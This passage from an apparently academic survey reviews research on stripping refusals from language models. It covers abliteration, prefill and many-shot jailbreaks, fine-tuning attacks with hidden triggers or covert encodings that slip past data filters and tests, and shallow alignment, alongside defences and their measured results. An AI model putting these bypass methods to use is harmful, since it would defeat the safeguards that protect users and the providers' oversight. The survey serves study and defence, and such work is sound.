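If the original matrix's output is $(5, 0)$, its component along $r$ is $0.6 \times 5 + 0.8 \times 0 = 3$. Subtracting $3r = (1.8, 2.4)$ leaves $(3.2, -2.4)$, which has no component along $r$ because $0.6 \times 3.2 - 0.8 \times 2.4 = 0$. An output of $(4, -3)$ already has no component along $r$, so the edit leaves it unchanged. In a real model, the edit leaves thousands of other directions unchanged too, which helps explain why it can remove refusals without ruining the rest of the model's behavior.

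The edit is also a very small LoRA adapter, because it adds $-r\,(r^{\top} W)$ to $W$, where $B$ has one column and $A$ has one row. It requires no training, and the attacker needs only a list of harmful requests, without answers. Arditi and colleagues estimated the cost for a 70-billion-parameter model at less than $5.

On 159 requests from *HarmBench*, the edited Qwen models complied 78% to 84% of the time with their standard system prompt. The edited Llama-2-7B complied 22.6% of the time with its system prompt and 79.9% without it, and the 70-billion-parameter Llama-2 complied 4.4% of the time with the prompt and 62.9% without it. An attacker who has the weights can leave out the system prompt, so the higher figures are the relevant ones. In the largest model from each family, scores on tests of knowledge, science questions and school maths changed by at most 1.5 points. Scores on TruthfulQA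 fell by 1.0 to 3.5 points, possibly because it includes questions about conspiracy theories and stereotypes, which are close to the subjects that models refuse.

A jailbreak prompt can also weaken the refusal direction that the weight edit removes. In Qwen 1.8B, a GCG-style adversarial suffix strongly suppressed activation along this direction, while random suffixes of the same length left it high. Arditi and colleagues examined only one suffix on one model, and they cautioned that the direction might represent "harm" or "danger" rather than refusal itself.

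### One direction or several

The experiments showed that removing one direction was enough to suppress most refusals in those 13 models, but left open whether removing a different direction could do the same. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues, 2025) searched for other directions by gradient descent, training a vector so that erasing it produced compliance and adding it produced refusal. It found cones of such directions, with up to five dimensions, in the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models tested.

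Directions at right angles to each other can still interact, because later layers mix them. Wollschläger and colleagues therefore also looked for directions that stayed equally strong when they erased the others. They found several, and in Gemma 2 2B each additional direction they erased raised the success rate. Erasing four or more produced a higher rate than erasing the difference-of-means direction. This suggests that the directions are not all versions of one mechanism, since erasing the second and third should then have added little.

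*SOM Directions are Better than One* (2025) finds several directions with less computation. It groups the activations for harmful requests around a grid of representative points, subtracts the average activation for harmless requests from each point, and searches the resulting directions for the most effective combination to remove.

How much the extra directions matter seems to depend on the model. Winninger (2026), in *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP*, found that removing the difference-of-means direction raised attack success to 80% on Qwen3 1.7B but only 7% on Qwen3 8B. Removing three directions with his method raised attack success on the 8B model to 62%, and removing five raised it to 73%. The 1.7B result is weaker evidence than the 80% suggests, because that model already complied with 20% of requests and became more compliant even when he removed random directions.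 On Qwen3 14B, removing five directions achieved only 19%, so either refusal has a more complicated structure in that model or the method fails to find it.

Some of the variety may be in how models refuse. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, computed separate directions for 11 sets of prompts that models decline or wrongly refuse, including harmful requests, questions with missing information and tasks beyond the model's abilities. The directions clearly differed, but adding any of them increased refusals of harmful and harmless prompts in much the same proportions. The style of refusal varied with the direction, from citing a policy to asking for clarification. Removing the safety direction nearly eliminated refusals on safety grounds, but the model still declined about 30% to 50% of the incomplete or impossible requests.

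A model's recognition of harm may also be separate from its refusal. *Minionese* (2026) summarises work by Zhao and colleagues (2025), who found one direction for harmfulness at the end of the user's instruction and another for refusal at the template tokens after it. A jailbreak can suppress the refusal direction while the model still represents the request as harmful. These findings have not made abliteration obsolete. In *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?*, Young (2026) found that newer models do not always resist it better than their predecessors.

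### Screening the data and adding refusals

The first defences dealt with training data, so only whoever ran the training could apply them. A company that sells fine-tuning can inspect a customer's examples and add its own. Someone who has downloaded the weights can skip both steps, and abliteration uses no training examples.

Qi and colleagues ran existing filters on their 100 harmful request-and-answer pairs. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged 17% of the requests and 21% of the answers, and two other tools did no better overall. The screening that OpenAI applied to fine-tuning data at the time flagged none of the pairs. GPT-4 flagged all 100 when given the usage policy and asked to judge them, so a much better filter was already possible. But none of the tools, including GPT-4, flagged the ten identity-changing examples.

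OpenAI had improved its filter by the time it offered fine-tuning for GPT-4. *Removing RLHF Protections in GPT-4 via Fine-Tuning* (2023) reported up to 95% success with 340 examples, but the filter blocked that dataset when Pelrine and colleagues later submitted it. The filter also rejected their own openly harmful datasets, including one with only ten examples. It accepted a set of 100 harmless question-and-answer pairs, however, and fine-tuning on them raised GPT-4's rate of harmful answers from 0.8% to 71.2%.

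That figure overstates the effect of the training alone, because each test request contained the beginning of a compliant answer. Another GPT-4 model, also trained only on harmless text, gave harmful answers 80.8% of the time with this addition and 3.5% without it. The untuned GPT-4 nearly always refused either way. The fine-tuning had made the model vulnerable to a simple jailbreak prompt, and a test using only plain requests would not have revealed this. Attackers have since designed training data to pass such filters.

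Mixing examples of refusal into the training data does not require identifying the harmful examples already there. The idea came from *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* (2023), in which Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues trained base models that had never learned to refuse. They added between 100 and 2,000 harmful requests with safe answers to 20,000 ordinary examples. Adding 500 to 1,000 was enough to reduce harmful answers substantially without lowering performance on general tests. With 2,000, the model refused to answer more than half of 50 harmless questions that sounded dangerous, such as how to kill weeds.

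Qi and colleagues also added safety examples to the fine-tuning data for GPT-3.5 Turbo, which already refused harmful requests. Adding 100 safety examples to the 100 harmful ones lowered the harmfulness rate after training from 91.8% to 23.0%. For the identity-changing data, ten safety examples lowered the rate from 87.3% to 13.0%. For Alpaca, 250 lowered it from 31.8% to 21.8%, and 1,000 did no better. In every case the model remained less safe than before fine-tuning.

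*Safe LoRA* (2024) proposes correcting the adapter instead of the data. For comparison, it also reports a better result for mixing, an attack success rate of 1.21% for Llama-2-7B-Chat after training on harmful examples. The two results come from different models, so they do not show how well mixing works in general.

A provider can also test the finished model before releasing it. Qi and colleagues showed how an attacker could get past such a test. They added three meaningless words to the end of each of the 100 harmful requests in the training data, then mixed in 100 harmful requests without those words, each answered with a refusal. The fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo gave harmful answers to only 4.2% of the test requests, close to the original model's 1.8%. When the same requests ended with the three words, the rate was 63.3%.

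## 2023 to 2025: fabricated assistant turns and prefilled answers

Fine-tuning makes a model comply by training it on examples of compliance. An attacker can often get a similar result without changing the weights by putting such examples into the conversation or writing the first words of the model's answer. Researchers had demonstrated both methods by the end of 2023.

### Priming attacks and prefills

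When Zou and colleagues designed GCG, they assumed that an attacker can write only in the user's message. In *Bypassing the Safety Training of Open-Source LLMs with Priming Attacks*, Vega, Chaudhary and colleagues (2023) pointed out that someone running an open-weight model can also write the beginning of the model's answer. This method, which they called a priming attack, requires only the model's next-token predictions for an input of any form. It is an early example of a prefill.

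They compared two kinds of opening on 485 harmful requests. One agreed to the request and restated it, like GCG's target openings. The other also began the requested content and stopped mid-sentence, where they expected the model to have trouble switching to a refusal. A base Llama-2 model wrote each of these longer openings in about a second, whereas GCG can take an hour or two per request.

The longer opening worked much better than the plain agreement on Llama-2-7B-Chat. One of the researchers labelled the model's answers by hand and counted 0.4% as harmful with no attack, 35.3% with the plain agreement and 90.9% with the longer opening. Llama Guard classified only 66.2% of the answers after the longer opening as harmful, apparently because phrases like "I'm sorry" caused it to miss harmful answers. For Vicuna-7B, Llama Guard's rates were nearly the same, at 85.4% with the plain agreement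 and 85.6% with the longer opening. All these rates measure compliance rather than usefulness, so they include some vague or wrong answers, as well as harmful answers in which the model backtracked at the end.

A hosted service can block priming by letting customers write only the user's message, as Vega and colleagues noted. But some services offered prefills as a feature, because they help developers keep a model's output in a format such as JSON. OpenAI's models after GPT-3.5 Turbo did not accept them. *Prefill-Based Jailbreak* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested six hosted models that did, using 520 harmful requests. One version of the attack used a fixed opening for the model's answer. In the other, an attacker model rewrote the opening after each failure, much as PAIR rewrites the request.

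| Model | PAIR | Fixed prefill | Optimised prefill |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 50.8% | 91.0% | 99.2% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 45.8% | 57.1% | 99.6% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 42.2% | 48.7% | 87.8% |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro Experimental | 39.0% | 36.5% | 85.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 12.3% | 12.1% | 22.7% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 21.9% | 4.0% | 12.2% |

The optimised prefill had several attempts at each request, which probably explains part of its lead over the fixed one. Claude's low figures are harder to interpret because its answers to optimised prefills often broke off after a few words, and Li and colleagues suspect that a separate filter stopped them. Prefills also worked much better on Claude when combined with a prompt attack. ReNeLLM, which rewrites a request and sets it in a new scenario, alone succeeded 37.7% of the time against Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Adding the fixed prefill raised this to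 72.7%.

### A few false examples

A language model can learn a task from examples in its input, with no change to its weights. Given several English words with their French translations, it will translate the next word. This is called in-context learning. Wei, Wang and colleagues used it as an attack in *Jailbreak and Guard Aligned Language Models with Only Few In-Context Demonstrations* (2023). They placed other harmful requests, each with a compliant answer, before the real request. (A different group wrote *Jailbroken*.)

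A few examples had little effect. GPT-4 complied with none of the requests after one example, 1% after five, 46% after ten and 81% after 20. Vicuna-7B's compliance rose from 8% after one example to 87% after ten. The smaller models could hold only 4,096 tokens, which left room for 10 to 15 examples.

To explain this, Wei and colleagues treat the model as a mixture. It behaves like a harmful model with weight $\lambda$ and like a safe one with weight $1-\lambda$, and safety training makes $\lambda$ small. Each harmful example is better evidence for the harmful component than for the safe one, by a factor of at least $e^{\Delta}$. The attacker can bring the risk within $\epsilon$ of the harmful component's level with

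$$k \ge \frac{1}{\Delta}\left(\ln 2 + \ln\frac{1}{\lambda} + \ln\frac{1}{\epsilon}\right)$$

examples. Suppose, with invented numbers, that $\lambda$ is one in a thousand and that each example doubles the odds of the harmful component. Ten examples then make the odds about even. If further safety training makes $\lambda$ a thousand times smaller, the attacker needs only ten more.

The same reasoning led to a defence in which the developer starts every conversation with examples of refusal. Two examples cut PAIR's success rate against Llama-2 from 26% to 2%. They helped less against an attack that used ten harmful examples, lowering its success rate against Vicuna from 87% to 56%.

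### Many-shot jailbreaking

Longer inputs made room for more examples. Anthropic's *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024) notes that models could take in about 4,000 tokens at the start of 2023, and that some could take in a million or more by April 2024. The company briefed other developers before publishing the attack. The full paper, *Many-shot Jailbreaking* by Anil, Durmus and colleagues, tested up to 256 examples, or "shots", on Claude 2.0, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B, although Llama 2's short input allowed fewer. A model with no safety training wrote the fabricated answers in the examples.

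After about 128 shots, all five models nearly always answered a yes-or-no personality test the way a psychopath typically would. The requests for harmful content, which the researchers tested on Claude 2.0, needed more shots to succeed.

| Shots | Violent or hateful | Deceptive | Discriminatory | Illegal or regulated goods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.4% | 1.2% | 0.8% | 0% |
| 32 | 3.9% | 18.4% | 8.2% | 11.7% |
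| 128 | 28.9% | 51.2% | 64.5% | 39.8% |
| 205 | 39.1% | 72.7% | 67.6% | 57.4% |

The longest of these inputs ran to nearly 70,000 tokens, and the rates had still not levelled off at that length. On 200 requests from *HarmBench*, prompts with 128 shots succeeded 31% of the time against Claude 2.0, compared with 2% for PAIR, the best earlier attack on that model in the benchmark.

Requests about deception succeeded even when the examples came from every category except deception, so an attacker does not need examples that match her request. The same requests failed when all the examples concerned discrimination, so the variety of the examples seems to matter more than their subject.

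### A written-out dialogue and an assistant message

An API customer can send a false dialogue as a series of turns. Anyone, including an ordinary chat user, can also type a whole dialogue into one user message, with labels such as "Question" and "Answer". This second method is strictly a prompt attack, even though it imitates a conversation history.

For their main results, Anil and colleagues probably tested something closer to fabricated turns than to a dialogue typed into one message. They sent the dialogue as a single query, but formatted it like the target's usual conversations. They also say the standard attack needs API access because ChatGPT and Claude.ai do not let users insert a false history.

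They also tried swapping the user and assistant labels, translating them, and replacing them with "Question" and "Answer". The attack still worked, if anything better than before. Even when they used words such as "banana" and "orange" as labels, the model's internal representations of those words came to resemble those of the real labels over the first few exchanges. A model can evidently identify the supposed speaker of each turn without the official labels.

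### The power law

The success rate shows little when an attack almost never works, so Anil and colleagues also measured the probability of harmful answers directly. Its negative logarithm followed a power law:

$$-\mathbb{E}[\log P(\text{harmful answer} \mid n \text{ shots})] = C\,n^{-a} + K$$

A lower value means the answer is more likely. $C$ sets the model's initial resistance, $a$ sets how quickly extra shots reduce it, and $K$ is the floor, which no number of shots can get below. If $K$ is zero and both axes are logarithmic, the relation is a straight line, with $C$ setting the intercept and $a$ the slope.

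Suppose a hypothetical model has $K = 0$, $C = 8$ and $a = 0.5$, and complies with probability $P$. After 256 shots, $-\ln P = 8/\sqrt{256} = 0.5$, which gives a 61% chance of compliance. Reaching the same chance would take 1,024 shots if $C$ were doubled, or 65,536 if $a$ were halved instead.

| Shots | $C = 8$, $a = 0.5$ | $C = 16$, $a = 0.5$ | $C = 8$, $a = 0.25$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03% | 0.00001% | 0.03% |
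| 16 | 14% | 1.8% | 1.8% |
| 256 | 61% | 37% | 14% |
| 1,024 | 78% | 61% | 24% |
| 65,536 | 97% | 94% | 61% |

Halving $a$ protects this model far better against a long attack than doubling $C$ does, but a one-shot test doesn't show this. In that test, halving $a$ makes no difference, while doubling $C$ cuts the chance of compliance from about one in 3,000 to one in nine million, so a developer who relies on it will think that doubling $C$ has solved the problem.

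Ordinary safety training mostly raised the intercept $C$ in the real experiments. Anil and colleagues tracked the power law through supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and the slope did not flatten in either. They then trained models specifically on attacks of up to ten shots, each ending in a harmless answer, and tested them on attacks of up to 30 shots. The intercept rose again but the slope hardly changed, so the attack needed more shots but still worked. That may be enough protection if the model accepts only short inputs, but combining the attack with another jailbreak can lower the intercept again.

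Harmless tasks, including general-knowledge and logic questions, also followed power laws. This suggests that the attack relies on ordinary in-context learning, and that a defence that blocked it entirely would also stop users from teaching a model by example. Larger models in the Claude 2.0 family generally had steeper slopes. In the invented model, raising $a$ from 0.5 to 1 would cut the 256 shots to 16.

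The mixture model predicts a faster change than the power law, because its remaining gap $\epsilon$ shrinks exponentially with the number of examples. The two papers measure different quantities, but the slower power law suggests that successive examples are not independent evidence of equal weight.

### Warnings and a flatter slope

Anil and colleagues had more success when they changed the prompt. They placed a warning before and after the incoming text, telling the model that the question might be a trick and that it could refuse. With 205 shots, this cut the attack's success rate from 61% to 2%. Twenty examples of refusal, the defence that Wei and colleagues had proposed, cut it only to 54%. Anil and colleagues did not measure how the warnings affected ordinary conversations or test an attack adapted to them. A model's host can add these warnings, but someone running an open-weight copy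 can leave them out.

Fine-tuning did flatten the slope in *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (Ackerman and Panickssery, 2025), which trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on about 4,000 examples. Some were long attacks ending in a suitable reply, and others were normal conversations and number puzzles that preserved in-context learning. Half of the attacks used the model's real role markers, and the other half used invented ones inside the user's message, as an attacker would have to if the host removed real markers from user input.

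With the longest inputs that fitted, 28 to 48 shots, the original model replied suitably to between 54% and 79% of harmful requests, depending on the dataset and judge. The trained model did so 96% to 99% of the time. On a test that taught the model to insult the user, training raised suitable replies from 3% or 4% to at least 97%. After training, adding more shots had no effect or slightly hindered the attacker on three of the four datasets, but still helped on the fourth. For that dataset, Ackerman and Panickssery projected that jailbreaks would begin at about 256 shots, which need four times as much text as the model can take in.

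Ackerman and Panickssery attribute the difference from the earlier result, which Panickssery had also worked on, to the examples with invented markers. They say the training did not carry over to new cases without those examples. The length of the training attacks may also matter. Anil and colleagues trained on up to ten shots and tested on 30, whereas Ackerman and Panickssery trained on up to 49 or 65 and tested on no more than 48. Their model accepts only 8,192 tokens, so its slope at hundreds of shots is unknown.

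The training did little measurable harm. The model refused fewer harmless requests than before and learned a new task from examples just as well. But its style changed, and in side-by-side comparisons of long, friendly conversations, the judges preferred the original model's replies more than twice as often as the trained model's.

### Shallow alignment

A prefill needs no examples at all, so the power law does not explain why it works. Qi and colleagues' 2024 paper on shallow alignment offers an explanation based on where in an answer refusal training has its effect. Qi and colleagues took 330 harmful requests and had a jailbroken GPT-3.5 Turbo answer them. They then fed each answer, one token at a time, to a chat model and to the base model it came from, and compared the two models' predictions at every position. Their measure was the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

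$$D_t = \sum_{v} P_{\text{chat}}(v \mid x, y_{<t}) \log \frac{P_{\text{chat}}(v \mid x, y_{<t})}{P_{\text{base}}(v \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

The sum runs over every token $v$ in the vocabulary, and $D_t$ is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities. For both Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B, $D_t$ was high over the first few tokens and much lower afterwards. In the detective-novel example, the chat model and its base version would assign very different probabilities to opening with "The murderer is", then similar probabilities to the name that follows.

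If the models differ mainly at the start of an answer, supplying the start should remove most of the difference. Prefilling five tokens of a harmful answer raised Llama-2-7B-Chat's attack success rate from near zero to 42.1%. The rate was 51.5% with ten tokens and 57.0% with 40, so most of the effect came from the first five. Qi and colleagues also made the base models begin with "I apologize, but I cannot", and the share of harmful answers fell from more than two-thirds to 2.1% for Llama and 1.0% for Gemma. A developer could therefore make a base model look safe by teaching it only to open with an apology.

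Training does little to teach a model more than that. People who write example answers do not begin a harmful answer and then refuse. Reinforcement learning scores answers that the model produces. Once the model opens with a refusal nearly every time, it rarely produces a harmful beginning for the training to penalise.

Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, add a mathematical reason for shallow alignment. After "I cannot", a base model can already predict much of the rest of a refusal. As in fine-tuning, training on tokens the model already predicts changes it little, because for a correct token with probability $p$, the training signal on that token's score has size $1-p$. Their proof assumes probabilities close to 1. In two base Llama models, the measured average probabilities rose sharply after the first few tokens but stayed well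 short of 1, so the effect should be weaker in practice than in the proof. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) also traces shallow alignment to training signals concentrated on early tokens.

Fine-tuning attacks also fit this account. When Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples, its predictions changed most at the first tokens. They repeated the attack with a penalty for changing the model's predictions, set much higher for the first five tokens than for the rest. The attack raised the rate of harmful answers to 88.9% without the penalty and to 4.6% with it. Like data screening, the penalty could protect a company's fine-tuning service but not downloaded weights.

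### Training a model to recover

Qi and colleagues also tried to make refusal deeper. They gave the model a harmful request $x$ and the first $k$ tokens of a harmful answer $h$, then trained it to continue with a refusal $r$ by minimising

$$-\log P(r \mid x, h_{\le k}; \theta)$$

For the detective-novel model, an example would begin "The murderer is" and break off into an apology for nearly spoiling the ending. Such text is incoherent, so ordinary training data contains nothing like it. The researchers used 256 harmful requests. The number of tokens of the harmful answer before the refusal, $k$, was zero half the time and otherwise a random number from 1 to 100. They also mixed in ordinary instructions, paired with answers Llama-2-7B-Chat had given before this training, to keep its other behaviour the same.

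| Attack on Llama-2-7B-Chat | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Prefill of 5 tokens | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Prefill of 40 tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| GCG | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Repeated sampling with varied settings | 54.9% | 11.3% |

Helpfulness fell only slightly, with the win rate against an older OpenAI model dropping from 51.8% to 49.5%. But GCG still succeeded about half as often as before, and fine-tuning on harmful data could still remove the refusals. The longest prefill tested was also well within the 100 tokens covered by training.

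Lyu and colleagues question whether depth is the right goal. They inserted a short harmful passage at a random point in a refusal and found that the model could go on to give a harmful answer, even after a long stretch of refusing. They propose training the model to recover from such insertions anywhere in an answer, using the most damaging of several random insertions each time. Models trained this way were more resistant to the insertions, and resisted prefills about as well as models with other defences.

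*ShallowDefend* (2026) still describes the alignment of current models as shallow. In its alternative, the model assesses the conversation and commits to a decision before it replies, so that safety training acts mainly around that decision. Overwriting the decision made the reply safer or less safe, depending on the change, so the decision remains a target for an attacker who can write the start of the output. The training also made the reply itself somewhat safer, regardless of the decision.

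### Three explanations of false history

Self-consistency, in-context learning and shallow refusal could each explain why false history works, but they predict different results.

If self-consistency is the cause, a single false statement that the model treats as its own should influence it, even on harmless subjects and at any point in an answer. *Written Once, Read Differently* (2026) tests this by placing "Yes" or "No" in a model's earlier turn and then asking a different question, usually as part of an opinion survey. Nothing tells the model to be consistent, and only one token differs between the two versions, so that token must cause any difference in the second answer. Within each model, the earlier answer changed the internal state along one direction shared across topics. How that change affected the next answer depended on the model's size and training, so self-consistency is unlikely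 to be equally strong in every model. The insertions by Lyu and colleagues also fit the self-consistency explanation, since they worked far from the start of an answer.

Self-consistency also predicts that fabricated text should be more persuasive when it carries an assistant label. Before any extra training, Llama-3.1-8B gave unsuitable replies to 44% to 46% of the requests in one harmful dataset after 48 shots with real role markers, but to only 1% with invented markers. Ackerman and Panickssery suspect that this small model partly failed to understand the invented markers. Anil and colleagues found that invented markers gave no such protection in a larger model, so it is unclear how much the label matters.

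If the forged examples work through in-context learning, their effect should grow gradually with each added example, larger models should learn faster, and unrelated examples should work if they are varied enough. The many-shot experiments found all of this, along with the same kind of power law on harmless tasks. But in-context learning cannot easily explain a five-token prefill, which contains no example of a request and its answer.

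According to the shallow-refusal account, the position of the false text matters most. A prefill skips the tokens on which refusal training has the most effect. After a fabricated turn, the model still writes the opening of its next answer and can refuse there. The account fits the weak results for short dialogues, such as GPT-4's 1% after five examples, but it does not explain why the model's own opening changes after 200 examples. In-context learning explains that change better.

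The explanations also overlap, since Lyu and colleagues derive shallow refusal from a form of self-consistency. Most of the dialogues in these experiments used examples on other subjects, so they are a poor test of whether a model will act consistently with a promise about the current request. The later Context Compliance Attack tests this more directly, with one fabricated turn on the same subject. In 2026, researchers ran experiments to look for the causes of prefill compliance inside the model.

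## 2025 to 2026: fine-tuning services that screen their training data

A company that fine-tunes a hosted model runs the training itself, so it can inspect the examples the customer uploads, test the finished model before releasing it, and screen its answers afterwards. OpenAI's data filter had improved since 2023, when it missed even openly harmful examples, but researchers kept finding ways past such checks.

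### What a provider can inspect

In early 2025, a training job on Microsoft's Azure service failed if the uploaded data contained harmful content above a set severity. The customer received a message listing the types of harm and was not charged. If training went ahead, Azure tested the finished model for harmful answers before the customer could deploy it. OpenAI rejects a dataset when too many examples violate its policies. It also checks every fine-tuned model, according to its *Safety checks*.

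A filter that screens training data for harmful text can miss harmful examples that an attacker has encoded or scattered among ordinary ones, and it can't detect an attack that uses only harmless examples. Halawi, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Covert Malicious Finetuning*, used examples that each looked innocuous to teach GPT-4 to answer encoded harmful requests in the same code. The model acted on harmful instructions 99% of the time, and the attack got past data inspection, safety tests, and classifiers on requests and answers.

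Tests of the finished model can miss a hidden trigger, such as the three meaningless words in Qi and colleagues' experiment, because the model will seem safe to a tester who doesn't know which words to add to the prompt.

Screening the later answers avoids that problem because the provider sees whatever the attacker extracts, but the screen has to detect it. *Fundamental Limitations in Defending LLM Finetuning APIs* (Davies, Winsor and colleagues, 2025) showed that checking training examples and answers one at a time cannot be enough, because an attacker can pass information through ordinary variations in harmless answers.

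Stricter tests can also reject honest customers. In *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a customer described training GPT-4.1 mini to plan data analyses. The finished model failed OpenAI's tests, even when the customer reused a dataset that had passed before. Someone replied that OpenAI had rolled out an update to prevent this from happening again.

### Training a model to fall for a prompt

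In *Illusory Safety* (Murphy, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues, 2025), the non-profit research institute FAR.AI tested GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Pro, the strongest models that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google let customers fine-tune in February 2025. It also tested an open-weight model, a 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek R1. Before fine-tuning, the models refused nearly all harmful requests, and the highest harmfulness score was Gemini's 6%. After fine-tuning, all four scored above 80% and refused very little.

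The scores come from StrongREJECT, a benchmark in which a judge model classifies each answer as a refusal or not and, if it isn't one, grades how specific and convincing it is. Vague answers score lower than detailed ones, so the score is stricter than a plain attack success rate. It still did not reflect all the damage to the models. One version of R1 scored over 93%, but when the researchers read its answers, they found that it had stopped reasoning and that its answers were considerably worse.

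Google's service did not block harmful data before training. OpenAI and Amazon, whose Bedrock service let customers fine-tune Claude, did block it, so the researchers hid the harmful examples among harmless ones. They thought a simple filter on the models' answers would have stopped these attacks, but not more sophisticated ones.

The attack trains the model to comply with a jailbreak. Suppose the publisher's model usually refuses to name the murderer, even when a user claims to be "checking answers for a quiz". An attacker could train it on questions about other novels, each with the quiz excuse and an answer that names the culprit. The model learns to answer when the excuse is present, and may still refuse when it is absent.

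Jailbreak-tuning fixes in advance the text $a$ that the attacker adds to the request, then looks for a change to the weights that raises

$$P(y \mid s, h, x \,\|\, a; \theta + \Delta\theta)$$

for compliant answers $y$. It thus combines the weights and prompt routes. Pelrine and colleagues had found a similar vulnerability in GPT-4 after training it on harmless text, but here the researchers created it on purpose.

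The full study, *Jailbreak-Tuning* (Murphy, Bowen and colleagues, 2025), compared ten combinations of training and prompting on seven hosted models, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash. The most effective jailbreaks set the model's helpfulness against its safety training, which Wei and colleagues had called competing objectives. Models trained on these jailbreaks scored 0.8 or more out of 1. The same jailbreaks had limited effect on the original models, and using them after ordinary harmful fine-tuning achieved only part of the effect of training on them.

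Stronger prompt attacks still scored lower than fine-tuning. PAP, ReNeLLM and Best-of-N, which makes many attempts at each request, all scored below 0.6 on Gemini 2.0 Flash and below 0.5 on the other models. Some prompt attacks' scores may also be too high. In the February tests, PAIR turned a question about which symptoms to report to a doctor to obtain amphetamines into one about a character in a story. The judge gave the answer a high score, although it would have helped the original user only indirectly.

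Jailbreaks that worked better on the original models also tended to work better after training. If that holds generally, a provider could use quick prompt tests to find the fine-tuning attacks it most needs to defend against. Murphy and colleagues caution that few of their prompts had much effect on the original models, so the evidence is limited.

It isn't clear why adding a jailbreak to the training data helps so much. In February, the researchers suggested that it concentrates the training on one weak point, but some additions that are not jailbreaks also helped. GPT-4o scored about 0.35 after ordinary harmful training, and at least 0.7 when the training examples and test requests both included an innocuous instruction about style. Such additions gave inconsistent results on the smaller Llama and Qwen models.

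Google's service did not screen the data, so the researchers could also measure how much protection a filter would provide if it forced attackers to dilute their harmful examples. Undiluted data raised Gemini 1.5 Flash's harmfulness score by around 50 percentage points more than diluted data did. For the newer Gemini 2.0 Flash, the difference was only 10 to 20 points, so the same filter would have protected it much less.

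Jailbreak-tuning did little damage to general knowledge. On a standard multiple-choice test, three of the four OpenAI models scored about as well as before, and GPT-4.1 mini scored worse. This is some evidence that the harmful answers would also be competent, but StrongREJECT does not measure whether they are correct.

### Attacks that keep the refusal

If fine-tuning mainly changes the first few tokens of an answer, a provider can have the original model write those tokens instead. Kazdan, Puri and colleagues (2026) tested this defence in *No, of Course I Can!*. The original model wrote the first 15 tokens of each answer, usually about a sentence, and the fine-tuned model continued from there. In effect, the defender prefills the answer. The provider already has the original model, so it doesn't need to change the training or find the harmful examples.

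The defence worked well against earlier attacks that used harmless data, such as training the model to open every answer agreeably or to adopt an obedient persona. It also undid most of the accidental damage from ordinary fine-tuning. To get around the defence, Kazdan and colleagues trained the model to refuse harmless requests on safety grounds and then answer them anyway, so that it would learn to continue after a refusal.

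| Training given to Llama-3-8B-Instruct | No defence | Llama Guard screens the answer | Original model writes the opening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary data | 47% | 25% | 14% |
| Agreeable openings | 56% | 19% | 10% |
| Obedient persona | 73% | 11% | 14% |
| Refusal, then an answer | 56% | 47% | 48% |
| Openly harmful data | 96% | 82% | 72% |

The figures are attack success rates on 300 harmful requests, and the original model's rate was 8.7%. Among the rows without openly harmful data, the new attack also did best against Llama Guard, probably because the opening refusal led Llama Guard to misclassify the data.

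For a harmful request, let $R$ mean that the answer opens with a refusal and $H$ that it turns out harmful. Then

$$P(H) = P(R)\,P(H \mid R) + P(\neg R)\,P(H \mid \neg R)$$

Before fine-tuning, Llama opened 90.7% of its answers with a refusal, and only 3.7% of those answers became harmful. Training it on agreeable openings cut the refusal rate to 13%, but still only 3% of answers that opened with a refusal became harmful, so forcing the model to open with a refusal made it safe again. The new attack left the refusal rate at 85.7% but raised the share of those answers that became harmful to 65%. Forcing a refusal then helped the attacker, because the model had learned to follow a refusal with a harmful answer.

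Together, the separate measurements imply a success rate of about 75% for the agreeable openings, but the measured rate was 56%, possibly because the researchers forced the openings to measure what followed. A model may continue a forced opening differently from one it generated itself. The difference between 3% and 65% is much too large for this to explain.

The attack also worked on hosted models. It raised GPT-4o's rate of harmful answers from 8.6% to 57% and Claude 3 Haiku's from 1.3% to 72%. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged 10.2% of the training examples, barely more than the 9.8% it flagged in the ordinary public dataset from which the researchers had made them. The attacks that used agreeable openings or an obedient persona left GPT-4o's rate at 6% or less, below the original 8.6%. Kazdan and colleagues suspect that OpenAI moderates fine-tuned models more strictly than its standard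 ones.

The researchers reported the attack to OpenAI in January 2025, which paid them a $2,000 bounty. Anthropic also acknowledged the vulnerability. The statements the companies approved for the paper do not describe a fix.

### Losing refusal from harmless samples

Guo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can Unlearn Refusal with Only 1,000 Benign Samples*, also targeted the link between the opening of a refusal and the rest of it. Their altered training samples contained no harmful requests or answers. On one set of harmful requests, the share of safe answers from Llama-3.1-8B fell from 94.4% to 33.7%. Ordinary fine-tuning, with the same settings and data from the same source, lowered it only to 88.5%, so the alteration caused most of the drop.

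To explain why training on harmless requests affects harmful ones, Guo and colleagues treat the model's internal state after the opening of a refusal as a mixture:

$$h = \rho\, h_{\text{refusal}} + (1-\rho)\, h_{\text{request}}$$

Here $\rho$ is the influence of the opening. If $\rho$ is 1, the request does not affect the state, so the training changes the model's response to harmless and harmful requests equally. For smaller values, the two changes differ by at most $K(1-\rho)$, where the proof treats $K$ as a constant. Because this is only an upper limit, the training might still transfer well when $\rho$ is small. The mixture is also an assumption.

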